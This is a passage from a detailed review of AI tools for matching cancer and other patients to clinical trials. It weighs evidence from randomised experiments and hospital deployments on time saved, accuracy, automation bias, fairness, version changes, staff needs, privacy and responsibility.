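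The randomised design makes this better evidence than a survey or an anecdote, because a real drop in accuracy must have come from working with the AI. However, when a study compares results on many criteria, one or two can look worse by chance. The design is weaker evidence about why the drop occurred. A coordinator might have accepted the wrong score without checking it, or read the source note carefully and still been misled. A more direct test would insert wrong suggestions at random and count how many the staff accepted.

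Parikh also describes the opposite problem, in which sceptical coordinators overruled the software on some criteria it had judged correctly, so the pair did worse than the software would have done alone. He calls this confirmation bias. It makes automation bias harder to correct, because a general warning to distrust the software would probably cause more of these mistakes. Telling staff how reliable the software is on each criterion seems more promising. They could then accept most of its biomarker results after a quick look and assess performance status themselves before seeing its answer.

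The coordinators did their reviews between August 2023 and July 2024, so the software is old by December 2026 standards. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but staff might check it less if it was usually right, and a rare mistake would then be more likely to go unnoticed.

### Quicker decisions on short notes

The third experiment tested TrialGPT 2.0, which gives each trial a score and a written rationale. Fang and colleagues divided 100 referral notes from the National Cancer Institute (NCI) into two groups of 50. Two clinicians assessed every patient for the same nine trials, and each had the software's help with a different group of notes. Each of the 900 patient-trial pairs therefore received one assisted and one unassisted judgement, and neither clinician saw the same patient twice. This counterbalancing prevents a fast clinician or an easy set of notes from favouring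 one condition.

With AI help, the clinicians took an average of 58.4 seconds to decide on all nine trials for a patient, compared with 129.8 seconds without it. This is a 55% reduction, from about 14 seconds per trial to between six and seven.

The reduction was similar in the two groups of notes, at 59% and 52%, and the clinicians' overall speeds did not differ significantly. Rearranging the published averages by clinician gives a less tidy result:

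| Clinician | With TrialGPT 2.0 | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41.2 seconds | 158.8 seconds | 74% less |
| The other | 75.5 seconds | 100.9 seconds | 25% less |

Each clinician's two figures come from different patients, so one clinician may have had harder notes when working without help. Or the two clinicians may have used the software very differently. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and two people are too few to predict how much time a whole department would save. The clinicians also recorded their own decision times and knew when they had help.

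Assistance barely changed how often the clinicians agreed with the reference labels, but it changed the kinds of mistake they made:

| Result over 900 pairs | TrialGPT 2.0 alone | Clinicians with it | Clinicians without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consensus | 89.0% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Unsuitable trial put in the top category | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Suitable trial put in the bottom category | 3 | 4 | 2 |

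Fang and colleagues emphasise the fall from 14 severe over-recommendations to one. The difference is large, but such errors can cluster, because a clinician who misunderstands one trial's criteria could make the same mistake for several patients. The other kind of severe error, where a patient would miss a suitable trial, rose from two to four. Those counts are too small to show that assistance did harm, but they provide no evidence that it reduced this kind of error.

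The reference labels also depended partly on the judgements under test. Before the experiment, another clinician had labelled all 900 pairs without seeing the software's output. That label became the consensus if it matched both the assisted and the unassisted judgement; otherwise, a fourth clinician decided. Both agreement rates are therefore probably higher than they would be against fully independent labels. The comparison between the two rates is fairer, since assisted and unassisted review each contributed one label per pair. It could still favour assisted review if the software's rationale persuaded the assisted clinician, whose label then affected the consensus.

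The researchers declared no competing financial interests. They did build the system, however, and the two clinicians whose decisions they timed are co-authors.

### Why the time results differ

The three experiments timed different parts of the work:

| Experiment | What the researchers timed | Reading left to staff | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECTIFIER | Time until a patient was found eligible | A brief check of accepted charts and none of rejected ones | Enrolment |
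| Parikh and colleagues | Minutes spent on a whole chart | Checking the software's findings against the chart | Accuracy of extracted facts |
| NCI experiment | Seconds spent deciding on each trial | The patient's note, which was not timed | Agreement with consensus labels |

The NCI clinicians read each patient's note before timing began. The notes averaged 325 words, which might take a minute and a half to read. Adding that time to both conditions would bring the totals to about 220 seconds without AI and 148 with it, a saving of a third. If staff had to spend ten minutes finding the facts in a full hospital record, saving the same 71 seconds would shorten the task by only about 10%. Parikh's coordinators worked on full charts, where finding and checking facts probably took up most of the 37 minutes.

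The original TrialGPT's 42.6% time saving also came from doctors reading prepared summaries. Wójcik and colleagues caution that nobody has shown whether such gains carry over to routine work at trial sites. Parikh and colleagues' result suggests that the gains may largely disappear if staff verify every fact.

RECTIFIER saved time differently, by sparing staff from opening most of the charts it rejected. Its result measures how soon eligible patients were identified, not how long staff spent on each one. A hospital can get a similar gain only if it lets software reject patients without staff checking their charts. Requiring staff to confirm every rejection, as careful coordinators might prefer, would remove much of the gain.

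No experiment measured everything a hospital would want to know. The RECTIFIER trial followed patients to enrolment but didn't establish how many eligible patients each group missed. Parikh and colleagues measured accuracy against blinded answers, but they used old, anonymised charts and so couldn't measure enrolment. The NCI experiment could count missed trials because it checked every patient against every trial, but it covered only nine trials, which specialists had already chosen as relevant.

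### Whether human review makes errors safe

Developers often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the NCI experiment gives this argument some support. TrialGPT 2.0 alone made eight severe over-recommendations, and at most one of them remained after clinicians reviewed its output. The software also helped prevent clinicians' errors, since clinicians working without it made 14 severe over-recommendations.

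Review was less effective at catching suitable trials that the software had missed. The software wrongly put three suitable trials in the bottom category, and the assisted clinicians put four there, so at least one of those four errors was a clinician's own. These clinicians saw every trial, including those the software had rated poorly, whereas staff in the RECTIFIER trial checked only the charts that the tool had accepted.

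Suppose RECTIFIER screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are eligible, with the sensitivity and specificity from its earlier test. It would accept about 185 eligible patients and 49 ineligible ones. A perfect reviewer of the accepted charts would remove all 49, so every patient who got a phone call would qualify. But the reviewer would not find the other 15 eligible patients, because nobody would open the 766 rejected charts. Manual screening, with the sensitivity measured in the same test, would miss about 20 eligible patients, so the tool may be no worse than the old method.

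Reviewers can also make mistakes when they do see the error, as the results on performance status suggest. Research on other medical tasks supports this. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Parikh's coordinators did so on average, but the NCI clinicians did not, since their overall agreement was no higher with the software than without it.

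The same analysis found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other, as happens in RECTIFIER's workflow. Having staff assess every chart alongside the software would probably catch more of its mistakes, but staff would again have to do the reading that the tool was meant to save them.

Checking a random sample of rejections is a less laborious safeguard. Cleveland Clinic researchers reviewed their own system's 46 proposed matches, rejecting three because of language-model errors, and also checked a random sample of 200 of the 1,446 patients the system had rejected. A sample of that size can detect a high rate of wrongful rejections, but even if it contained none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or some 22 eligible patients among the 1,446.

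## Use in working clinics

In the experiments that compared matching with and without AI, researchers chose the patients and trials in advance. A working clinic has to find trials for whichever patients its doctors refer, from a list that changes as trials open and close. Several US cancer centres announced in 2026 that they were using or testing matching software under these conditions, but few have published results.

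### The Illinois tumour board

A precision oncology tumour board is a regular meeting of specialists who look for treatments and trials suited to the genetic changes in a patient's cancer. Fang and colleagues tested TrialGPT 2.0 on cases that came before the University of Illinois board in Chicago from February to July 2026. Doctors referred patients in the usual way, with a question for the board and a summary of the patient's history, molecular results and earlier treatment. The summaries averaged 168 words.

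Clinicians then searched for trials as they normally would. TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately, using the same summary and a list of nearly 1,900 trials that the researchers updated every week. The board reviewed both sets of proposals together and chose which trials to recommend. The analysis covers 27 cases and excludes one other patient, who died before the board met.

| Who found the recommended trial | Trials |
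|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 only | 37 |
| Clinicians only | 9 |
| Both | 8 |
| Total | 54 |

The clinicians' search alone would have produced at least one recommendation for 11 patients. Adding the software's proposals raised this to 21 patients. Neither search produced a recommendation for the other six.

Because the two searches ran in parallel, the researchers could see what each one contributed. Only TrialGPT 2.0 found a trial that the board recommended in ten cases. Only the clinicians did in three, because the software had read the criteria too literally. Both contributed in the remaining eight. If the two searches were equally likely to find at least one suitable trial for a patient, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about 9% of the time. The difference in the number of trials is more striking, but several trials for one patient don't count as independent evidence.

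A second set of proposals can add recommendations but can't remove any, and a second clinician searching the same list would probably have added some too. The study had no such comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 11 to 21 came from using AI and how much from searching twice.

TrialGPT 2.0 found eight of the 17 recommended trials that the clinicians had found (47%), and the clinicians found eight of the 45 that TrialGPT 2.0 had found (18%). This small overlap suggests that both searches missed many suitable trials, and there were probably others that neither found.

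TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, about 13 per patient. The clinicians recommended 45 (13%), judged 282 eligible but didn't recommend them, and judged 12 ineligible. Sometimes they turned down an eligible trial because standard treatment or a more precisely targeted drug was a better choice, or because the referring doctor had asked only about the diagnosis. Fang and colleagues don't report how many trials the clinicians' own search proposed or how long either list took to review, so it's unclear which source was more efficient.

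### Whether the board knew the source

Fang and colleagues do not report hiding the source of each trial from the board members, who may well have known which ones the software had proposed. Knowing this could have led enthusiasts to accept borderline trials or sceptics to reject good ones. The software also gave a written rationale for each proposal, which could have made its trials more persuasive than a bare entry on the clinicians' list.

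In this study, "recommended" meant that the board had put the trial on its final list. Nobody outside the board checked those choices. In a stricter test, independent specialists would judge the two sets of proposals, mixed together and presented in the same format.

### Why 37 extra recommendations need not mean 37 enrolments

The 21 patients had 54 recommendations, an average of 2.6 each. Because a patient can usually join only one treatment trial at a time, most of the extra recommendations could not have led to an extra enrolment. The number of patients who would otherwise have had no recommendation, ten, is a better measure of the possible benefit.

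If their doctors invited all ten patients, 55% to 80% accepted (as in the studies Kern cites), and a quarter of those then failed formal screening, four to six would enrol. This estimate is optimistic for patients with advanced cancer, who may become too ill to take part, and it assumes that every trial still had a place. Fang and colleagues didn't follow the patients to referral, consent, screening or enrolment, so the number who enrolled is unknown and could be zero.

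### PRISM at Mount Sinai and other launches

Mount Sinai (2026) announced on 8 January that it had launched PRISM, a matching platform, across its New York hospitals. The company Triomics built PRISM around OncoLLM, its language-model system for cancer care. The launch includes hospitals in Queens, Brooklyn and South Nassau, as well as the main academic hospital, where trial participation has traditionally been concentrated.

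Mount Sinai says patients at all these sites now have the same access to trials. The software may well search their records equally, but a patient in Queens might still have to travel to another hospital for every trial visit. The announcement gives no figures for matches, referrals or enrolments, though Mount Sinai has promised to publish outcomes later. The most useful figure would be the number of patients enrolled from each hospital before and after the launch.

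Two other centres have announced work with Triomics. Regenstrief Institute's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Trial Screening in Real-World Oncology Workflows* (2026) describes an evaluation at Indiana University Health, supported by a grant from the drug company Eli Lilly. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK to Deploy Triomics' AI Platform to Improve Clinical Trial Matching* sets out the New York cancer centre's plans to introduce the software in two phases and eventually use it for all its trials. These announcements suggest that hospitals want such tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work.

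### TrialMatch and the SWOG study

Mednet developed TrialMatch with a $2 million contract from the National Cancer Institute and began rolling it out to oncologists in August 2026. The tool works from a doctor's questions instead of a hospital's records. A doctor can describe a case in ordinary language and get a list of nearby trials that are recruiting.

TrialMatch can also suggest trials to doctors who weren't looking for them. Mednet has a library of more than 22,000 clinical questions with answers from experts. When a doctor looks up one of these questions, the tool now shows short descriptions of relevant trials beside the answer. This could help patients whose doctors would not otherwise have considered a trial.

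SWOG is running a six-month study of TrialMatch. It will invite some of its investigators who use Mednet to complete surveys before and after using the tool. It will then combine their answers with data on Mednet use and on enrolment in trials supported by the National Cancer Institute. SWOG mainly wants to find out whether TrialMatch makes oncologists more aware of relevant trials and whether they refer more patients. The study should run until about February 2027 and has no results yet.

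SWOG's plan includes enrolment data, which the Illinois study lacked, but the announcement doesn't mention a control group. Without one, a rise in referrals could come from TrialMatch or from the opening of a popular new trial. Comparing doctors who have the tool with similar doctors still waiting for it would help show which. The survey participants may also be unrepresentative. About two thirds of the oncologists on Mednet work at community sites, but SWOG investigators already take part in research and probably know more about trials than most of their colleagues. Mednet's co-founder, Nadine Housri, is also a SWOG member, which is another reason to want a comparison group.

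### A prostate-cancer trial in Philadelphia

The University of Pennsylvania used software to decide which charts staff should read first when prescreening patients for a national phase III prostate cancer trial. The software was a neurosymbolic model, which combines a neural network, such as a language model, with logical rules. So Hee Ahn presented the results at the ASCO Quality Care Symposium in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) reports that the model made prescreening more efficient and increased the diversity of the patients considered eligible. The written summary gives no figures for either improvement.

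A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah appears to describe the same study, since the university, disease and design match. The researchers planned to include 300 men with prostate cancer who had an upcoming appointment. Software from Mendel would extract the trial's criteria from each anonymised chart and put the men who met the most criteria at the top of a list. Staff would then review the charts and flag the eligible men.

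The main outcome in the registry is the number of eligible patients found per ten charts read. This measures how well the software sorts the charts, but it can improve even if staff find fewer eligible patients overall. Suppose 30 of the 300 men are eligible. Staff who read the charts in random order find one eligible man per ten charts on average. If the software puts 20 of the 30 among the first 100 charts, staff who stop there find two per ten but miss the other ten men.

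The study uses historical controls, patients whom staff had screened earlier without the software. Staff experience or the clinic's mix of patients may have changed since then, and either change could affect both efficiency and diversity. The registry doesn't list enrolment as an outcome. Parikh, who interviewed Ahn for the article, has disclosed an ownership interest in Mendel.

### How far each evaluation followed patients

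| Place or tool | Evidence so far | Last step measured |
|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois | Results for 27 cases | Board recommended a trial |
| Massive Bio | Results for 3,804 patients | Oncologist confirmed a match |
| University of Pennsylvania | Conference report | Staff judged a patient eligible |
| TrialMatch | Study under way | None yet |
| Indiana University Health | Evaluation announced | None yet |
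| Mount Sinai | Launch announced | None yet |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, with Triomics | Plan announced | None yet |

None of these sources reports how many patients doctors referred, or how many consented, enrolled or failed formal screening. Massive Bio counted matches that an oncologist confirmed, but such a match may never reach the patient. The RECTIFIER trial in Boston remains the best evidence on enrolment.

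A tool can increase enrolment and still burden many patients who fail screening, so a hospital that reports only enrolment gives an incomplete picture. Suppose a clinic normally sends 100 patients to formal screening and 25 fail. With the software it sends 200, and 40% fail. Enrolment rises from 75 to 120, and screen failures rise from 25 to 80. Some of those 80 people will have had extra scans or biopsies for a trial they couldn't join.

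### Differences by race, sex, age and site

There is little evidence on whether these systems work equally well for different groups of patients. The main published result comes from Massive Bio's study of its own platform. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), a commentary on that study, reports an F1 gap of about seven points between white and Black patients and attributes it to differences in documentation.

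The gap in F1 could come from lower sensitivity or lower positive predictive value. If both measures are 82%, F1 is also 82%. It falls to 75% if sensitivity drops to 69%, which means that the software misses 31 of every 100 suitable trials instead of 18. F1 falls by the same amount if positive predictive value drops to 69% instead, but then the harm is mostly extra checking, which is much less serious for patients than missing suitable trials.

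F1 can also differ between groups even when the software is equally accurate for both. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, F1 is about 78% when a fifth of the possible matches are suitable, but 73% when only 15% are. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group. If poorer documentation explains the gap, a better language model might reduce it, but could not recover facts that nobody wrote down.

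The RECTIFIER researchers found no significant racial, ethnic or gender differences between the patients enrolled with and without AI, though the numbers were small. Fang and colleagues report their patients' ages and sexes but not accuracy by group. They argue that TrialGPT 2.0 addresses bias partly because it needs no special training on past matching decisions. This removes one way for old biases to enter the system, but the underlying language model may also be biased, and only results for each group would show whether accuracy is equal.

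Results by type of site are also scarce. Fang and colleagues' earlier test on past cases included a group from a community radiation-oncology programme, but the main results combine it with three other groups. The Illinois study covers a single academic centre.

### Patients with incomplete or foreign-language records

Software can rank a patient too low if she was previously treated elsewhere, even if it reads the available record correctly. Suppose Ruth meets all ten criteria for a trial, but her local record confirms only six because the rest of her history is at another hospital. Another patient meets nine criteria and clearly fails the tenth. Software that ranks patients by the number of criteria met, as in the Philadelphia registry entry, would put the ineligible patient above Ruth. It would be better to rank patients lower for criteria they clearly fail and flag missing facts separately.

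TrialGPT 2.0 estimates its confidence separately from its score for how well a patient fits a trial. Fang and colleagues tested the confidence estimate on 100 patient-trial pairs by removing either a fact needed to judge the trial, such as a mutation, or an irrelevant one. Confidence fell much more when they removed a needed fact. They didn't report whether the fit score, which largely determines a trial's place on the list, also changed. The test therefore doesn't establish that the best trials for patients with sparse records stay high on the list.

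There seem to be no published results from live use on notes in languages other than English. The models in Nancy read French reports well, but the cases were past ones and the reports were all in French. A US hospital has a different problem if most of a patient's file is in English and the only account of her chemotherapy is a letter in Spanish. The hospital could test for this by translating one important document in each of a set of charts and checking whether the verdicts change.

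Some patients never enter the search. The Illinois board sees only patients whom doctors refer, and the Philadelphia process required a diagnosis code and an upcoming appointment. TrialMatch can help only patients whose doctors use Mednet. A system-wide search like Mount Sinai's could reach more people, including those whose doctors rarely mention trials, but it still depends on what their records contain. To find out who is missing, a hospital needs to compare the patients its software proposes with everyone it treats for the disease.

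### What to recheck after a change

A good result applies to the version that researchers tested, and a matching system can change in several ways. Fang and colleagues recommend treating any substantive change to the language model, prompts, search step, trial list or matching policy as a new version, and testing it locally before clinical use. They don't define "substantive". The Illinois trial list changed every week, and repeating a full evaluation that often would be impractical, so a clinic needs to decide which changes call for which checks:

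| Change | Possible problem | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Good trials score below the old cut-off | Rerun past cases and compare the categories |
| New prompt or matching policy | Fixing one error causes another | Include cases unrelated to the fix |
| Longer trial list | The search step drops suitable trials | See whether known matches reach the shortlist |
| Closed trial or treatment arm | The software still recommends it | Confirm with the trial team before telling the patient |
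| Amended protocol | Earlier verdicts are out of date | Reassess patients whom the old criteria excluded |

Changing the language model will sometimes be unavoidable. TrialGPT 2.0 mainly uses GPT-4.1, which OpenAI may withdraw. Fang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the public datasets and found a broadly similar pattern of results, but those tests measured only the order of the trials, not their categories. If a new model scored every trial five points lower, the order would stay the same, but a trial that had scored 93 would drop from "Highly Recommended" to "Possible Match", and staff who read only the top category would no longer see it.

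Once a list passes 1,500 trials, TrialGPT 2.0 assesses only a shortlist of them. In the Illinois set-up, the shortlist has 267 trials by default, about 14% of the total. A clinic whose list grew from 1,490 to 1,510 trials could therefore start missing matches that the language model would have recognised.

Protocol amendments can affect patients the software has already assessed. If a trial shortens the required gap after chemotherapy from six weeks to three, a patient the software rejected last month may now qualify. Updating the trial list does not reassess her, so the clinic has to run her case again. If an amendment makes a criterion stricter, a patient who matched before may no longer qualify, so staff should recheck anyone they have proposed but not yet enrolled.

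Past decisions are a convenient test set for new versions. The Illinois team could save the 54 trials that its board recommended, along with the patient summaries and the trial descriptions as they stood at the time. A new version should still find the 45 that TrialGPT 2.0 found, and ideally some of the nine it missed. The test would be quick, since the system averaged 22 seconds per patient in a separate test. But because 45 is a small sample, a new version that found all of them could still miss up to about 6% of the trials that TrialGPT 2.0 would find.

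A hospital that adopts someone else's system has to create its own test set, as Syed and colleagues did when they adapted the original TrialGPT in San Antonio. Their set included only 11 eligible patients, so other hospitals should try to include more patients known to qualify.

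## What clinicians and research staff require

Staff can ignore a matching tool, check its answers carefully or accept them too readily. Researchers have studied what staff want from these tools mainly through small surveys and interviews, which reveal complaints and preferences better than they predict behaviour.

### The TrialGPT 2.0 survey

Fang and colleagues gave a questionnaire to clinical reviewers who had used TrialGPT 2.0 or reviewed its output. Thirteen people completed it, rating eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 104 ratings, 85 (82%) were 4 or 5. These are the averages for seven of the statements:

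| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I saw no violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content | 4.92 |
| Overall, I was satisfied | 4.54 |
| The system was user-friendly | 4.54 |
| The outputs were easy to understand | 4.38 |
| It fitted well into my clinical workflow | 4.31 |
| It increased my confidence in my screening decisions | 3.92 |
| It reduced the time I needed for trial review | 3.85 |

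The other statement was that the outputs were relevant and meaningful for screening.

The item with the top score, which Fang and colleagues call "content safety", is about offensive or harmful text, not whether the matches were correct. A politely worded recommendation of an unsuitable trial would probably still earn a 5. Without this item, 72 of the remaining 91 ratings (79%) were favourable.

With 13 respondents, a one-point change in one person's rating would eliminate the difference between the two lowest averages. The low rating for time saved is still surprising, given the 55% reduction in the National Cancer Institute experiment. But that experiment timed only the decisions on nine trials, and the respondents may have considered the whole job, including preparing a patient summary and reading the extra proposals. The questionnaire had no item on whether respondents had noticed mistakes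 or would keep using the system.

### Surveys and interviews with other groups

The most detailed requests come from research coordinators, who do much of the prescreening. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Study Matching* (Goodwin, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with eight coordinators at the Medical University of South Carolina, which was building a matching tool. Each coordinator attended one session, watched a demonstration of the prototype and answered structured questions. Their responses were based on that demonstration, not on months of use.

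Two larger surveys cover trial sites more broadly. myTomorrows' *The referral readiness gap* (2026) presents answers from 100 US site staff, including coordinators and research nurses. Fierce Biotech reported that 52% said at least a fifth of referred patients proved ineligible before formal screening began. In the survey, 76% thought personalised help for patients would be of high or very high value, but myTomorrows is a health technology company with a commercial interest in that answer. Site Solutions Summit's *2026 Site Landscape Survey* (2026) covers about 126 research sites, three fifths of them in North America, but its questions were about AI at trial sites in general. About 46% of sites were considering AI, and half of the sites already using it used it for recruitment.

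There seem to be no published interviews with patients about AI trial matching. The nearest evidence is *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, which covers clinical AI in general. Its 21 participants sat on hospitals' patient and family advisory councils. They agreed strongly that patients should be told how AI is used (4.48 out of 5) and firmly rejected letting it make treatment decisions by itself (1.38). They were neutral about needing a way to opt out. Nearly all were white and 81% had a degree, so other patients may feel differently. If nobody checks its rejections, matching software influences which options patients hear about, even though it doesn't choose treatments.

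Experts have added their own requirements. CT:IQ's *Using Artificial Intelligence in clinical trial recruitment* (2025) is practical guidance for Australian trial sites. Wójcik and colleagues draw on 94 sources to propose a checklist for sites, but stress that nobody has validated it. Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, describes doctors' difficulties in *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, a July 2026 commentary for ASCO AI in Oncology.

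| Requirement | Clinicians or staff who raised it | Guidance or developers who recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons linked to the source record | Coordinators in South Carolina | CT:IQ, as transparency about the criteria applied |
| Visible missing data | None in these studies | Fang and colleagues; Kern |
| Power to override | Clinicians interviewed about AI in general | CT:IQ |
| Local validation | Coordinators, as demonstrated accuracy | Fang and colleagues; Wójcik and colleagues |
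| Current trial lists | Jiang | Fang and colleagues |
| Fit with existing work | Coordinators; surveyed sites | Yaacov and colleagues |
| Privacy | Surveyed sites, about AI in general | CT:IQ |
| Clear responsibility | None in these studies | CT:IQ; Wójcik and colleagues |

Staff may care about missing data and responsibility despite the gaps in the middle column, because eight coordinators and a few fixed questionnaires could easily miss a common concern.

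### Checking and overruling a match

The coordinators worried that the software would propose unsuitable patients and overlook suitable ones. They said three things would increase their trust: working with the designers to understand the method, seeing where in the record the software had found each criterion, and finding from experience that it was right.

TrialGPT 2.0 only partly meets the second request when it works from a clinician's summary. A reviewer can check its reasons against the summary, but if the summary gives the wrong date for Ruth's last scan, the reviewer has to open the hospital record to discover the error.

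Users of other medical AI also want more explanation. In *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, a project testing cancer models, only 23% of 65 responses agreed that no further explanation was needed for trust. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews about clinical AI in general, in which clinicians regarded the power to override it as non-negotiable.

For recruitment, CT:IQ recommends giving people a way to review or override the software's suggestions, such as by checking the list of patients the software has excluded. Staff who review only the proposed matches never see these patients.

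The coordinators also suggested a "watch list" for patients who fail a criterion that could change. If Ruth's kidney function is slightly too low this week, the software could reconsider her after the next blood test. A temporary failure like this needs a date for checking again, whereas a missing result needs someone to find it now.

### Local tests and up-to-date trials

Wójcik and colleagues scored the evidence for different uses of AI in running trials on a scale from 0 to 8. Patient matching was among the best supported uses, but no use scored above 6. Most matching studies used past records or simulated screening. They argue that a hospital should assess the whole process, including the staff who review the output, and not only the model.

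The coordinators' comments suggest that one local test may not suit every trial. If few patients meet the inclusion criteria, they would want the software to find as many candidates as possible, but if many do, they might prefer it to apply the exclusions accurately and produce a shorter list. A hospital could therefore reasonably set different cut-offs for two trials that use the same software.

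Doctors also need the tool's list of trials to be current. Jiang points out that no clinician can remember every closed arm, new patient group and amended protocol, and that nobody is paid to keep track of them. Even with weekly updates, as in Illinois, a closed arm could appear open for several days.

### Fitting into a coordinator's day

Coordinators in South Carolina often start with "gatekeeper" criteria, the ones that most frequently rule people out. They also know where to look for candidates, such as the clinic list of a doctor who treats the relevant disease. They wanted software to support these habits and to let them change which criteria come first, because the best gatekeeper may become clear only after screening starts. Some coordinators check all patients for one trial at a time, while others check one patient at a time against all trials, so they wanted a tool that could do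 both.

Research sites may not want a separate matching website, even if its matches are good. In the Site Solutions Summit survey, 71% of sites managed at least five computer systems per study, in some cases more than 20, and 41.7% said their top technology problem was having too many systems to learn and maintain.

*Pre-Screening Reimagined* (2025), an article from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), describes prescreening as uncompensated work that strains budgets and staff. Surveyed sites called recruitment underfunded more often than any other item (52.8%). A tool that produces more candidates to check could add to this unpaid work even if it shortens each check.

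### Privacy

Cybersecurity and privacy were the most common barrier to using AI: 35.7% of the surveyed sites named them, while 21.4% named regulatory concerns. Another 27.4% had no hesitation about using AI.

Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool* that formal guidance on AI in recruitment is still limited. CT:IQ sets out how existing Australian rules apply. Searching patient records for trial candidates is a secondary use of data, so a site must identify a legal authorisation for it. CT:IQ also advises a privacy assessment before anyone enters personal information into an AI system. Recruiters should consider asking patients for consent to this use and, if that is impracticable, must apply to an ethics committee for a waiver.

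TrialGPT 2.0's web interface reduces the privacy risk by working without names or other identifying details and keeping what users enter for no more than 24 hours. However, somebody must prepare a suitable summary of the patient. A tool that searches the whole hospital record avoids that work but needs access to far more personal data.

*Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* combines a review of 47 articles with expert interviews. The experts disagreed about anonymisation, consent and whether these tools make access to trials fairer. The articles focused on accuracy and efficiency, with little discussion of these questions.

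### Who answers for the decision

Developers generally say that clinicians make the final decision. Fang and colleagues leave recommendation, referral and enrolment to clinicians, and Kern assigns final eligibility decisions to the principal investigator. Shaalan Beg of the company ConcertAI takes the same position in Targeted Oncology's interview *Human Oversight in the Era of AI-Enabled Trial Matching* (2026).

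That covers the patients whom the software proposes. It is less clear who is responsible when the software rejects an eligible patient and no clinician considers them. CT:IQ recommends recording who is responsible for problems with the AI and giving staff written instructions on how they may use it. It adds that using AI doesn't reduce the investigator's duty to make sure selection is fair and justified.

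Wójcik and colleagues want enough documentation for an inspector to reconstruct any decision that AI influenced. This is hard because a matching tool may affect who enters a trial without appearing in the trial's protocol. For Ruth, the hospital would need to keep the software version, the trial criteria and the records the tool used, and the name of the person who accepted or overruled its answer.

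### Emailing the investigator

Kern's TrialTriage, published in August 2026, checks seven criteria and emails the investigator to request any fact that is missing or unclear. If there is no reply, it sends a second request after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48 hours. When a reply arrives, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assesses whether it contains useful information and extracts the facts, and fixed rules then classify the patient again. Finally, the system emails the investigator to request approval of all the classifications.

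Kern tested the system on 90 invented pancreatic-cancer patients, each described in two or three sentences. The system classified all 90 correctly and sent every ambiguous case to the investigator. The rules had initially treated "pancreatic cancer" and "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" as different diseases. Kern corrected this after seeing the errors, then ran the final test on the same cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on new ones.

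The test of the email exchange was much smaller. Of six ambiguous cases, four got a definite answer after the investigator replied. The other two stayed ambiguous because the replies contained nothing the system could use.

The study doesn't establish whether busy investigators would answer. Earlier studies Kern cites found that 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified from the available data. At that rate, screening 1,000 patients would leave the investigator with questions about 200 to 250 of them. It might be better to send routine questions, such as those about a missing blood result, to a coordinator first.

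Waiting 48 hours may also be too long for some patients. Kern cites a study in which processing took 48 hours after a scan showed that the cancer had grown, and 20% of patients started another treatment before anyone was notified about a trial. To use the test system with real patients, a hospital would need to replace the Gmail messages that triggered it with something secure and keep logs for longer than seven days.

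### Whether finding the trial is enough

Jiang argues that most companies in this field are working on the wrong problem. An oncologist who receives an alert must still find out how long the patient has to be off earlier drugs, whether the trial requires a biopsy, when screening must happen and whom to call. The answers differ for every trial. Doctors in community clinics do this work unpaid, and their productivity depends on how many patients they see, so time spent on a trial costs them money. Jiang warns that even a perfect match may not be acted on. He thinks the matching software that succeeds will show the doctor what to order, whom to call and what to tell the patient that week.

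Jiang says matching gets "about 20%" of the way to a solution, but he gives no calculation. The best evidence for his argument is a randomised trial of 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, published in April 2025, which Yaacov and colleagues discuss at length. An AI model read the patients' notes for signs that their cancer had grown, then notified their oncologists about trials that matched the tumour's genetics. Patients whose doctors received these alerts were no more likely to enrol in a trial than the others.

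Yaacov and colleagues conclude that better matching alone is unlikely to raise enrolment much. Kern blames the matches instead, because 23.2% of the notifications were rejected because patients lacked clinical features that the trials required. That can't be the whole explanation, since most notifications were not rejected for this reason. But it means the experiment tested genetic matching combined with well-timed alerts, not a full check of eligibility. Dana-Farber's oncologists may also have known about many of the trials already, so alerts might help more in a community clinic.

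In the RECTIFIER trial, by contrast, staff phoned the eligible patients, and enrolment rose. That fits Jiang's argument, although a heart-failure study of remote care differs from a cancer drug trial in many other ways.

Nobody seems to have replied to Jiang directly, but the Illinois tumour-board results provide a counterargument. For ten patients, the board recommended trials that only TrialGPT 2.0 had found. Help with referrals would not have got those patients into trials that their doctors had overlooked.

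The two positions are compatible because the number of referrals is the number of matches doctors hear about multiplied by the share they act on. Suppose 100 patients each have a suitable trial. If their doctors hear about it in 40 cases and act on a quarter of those, the result is ten referrals. Doubling either the number of matches they hear about or the share they act on gives 20 referrals, and doubling both gives 40. If doctors act on very few matches, even perfect matching produces few referrals.

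Yaacov and colleagues propose that AI should also help with the later steps. The software would show trials beside standard treatments while the doctor is choosing a treatment. It would check appointments, estimate travel, flag insurance problems and prepare the referral. It would also write plain-language summaries for patients, show open trials to nurses and coordinators, and record why patients declined. The proposals are sensible, but they are based on the team's experience at one cancer centre, and the paper doesn't test them.

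### Whether approval predicts use

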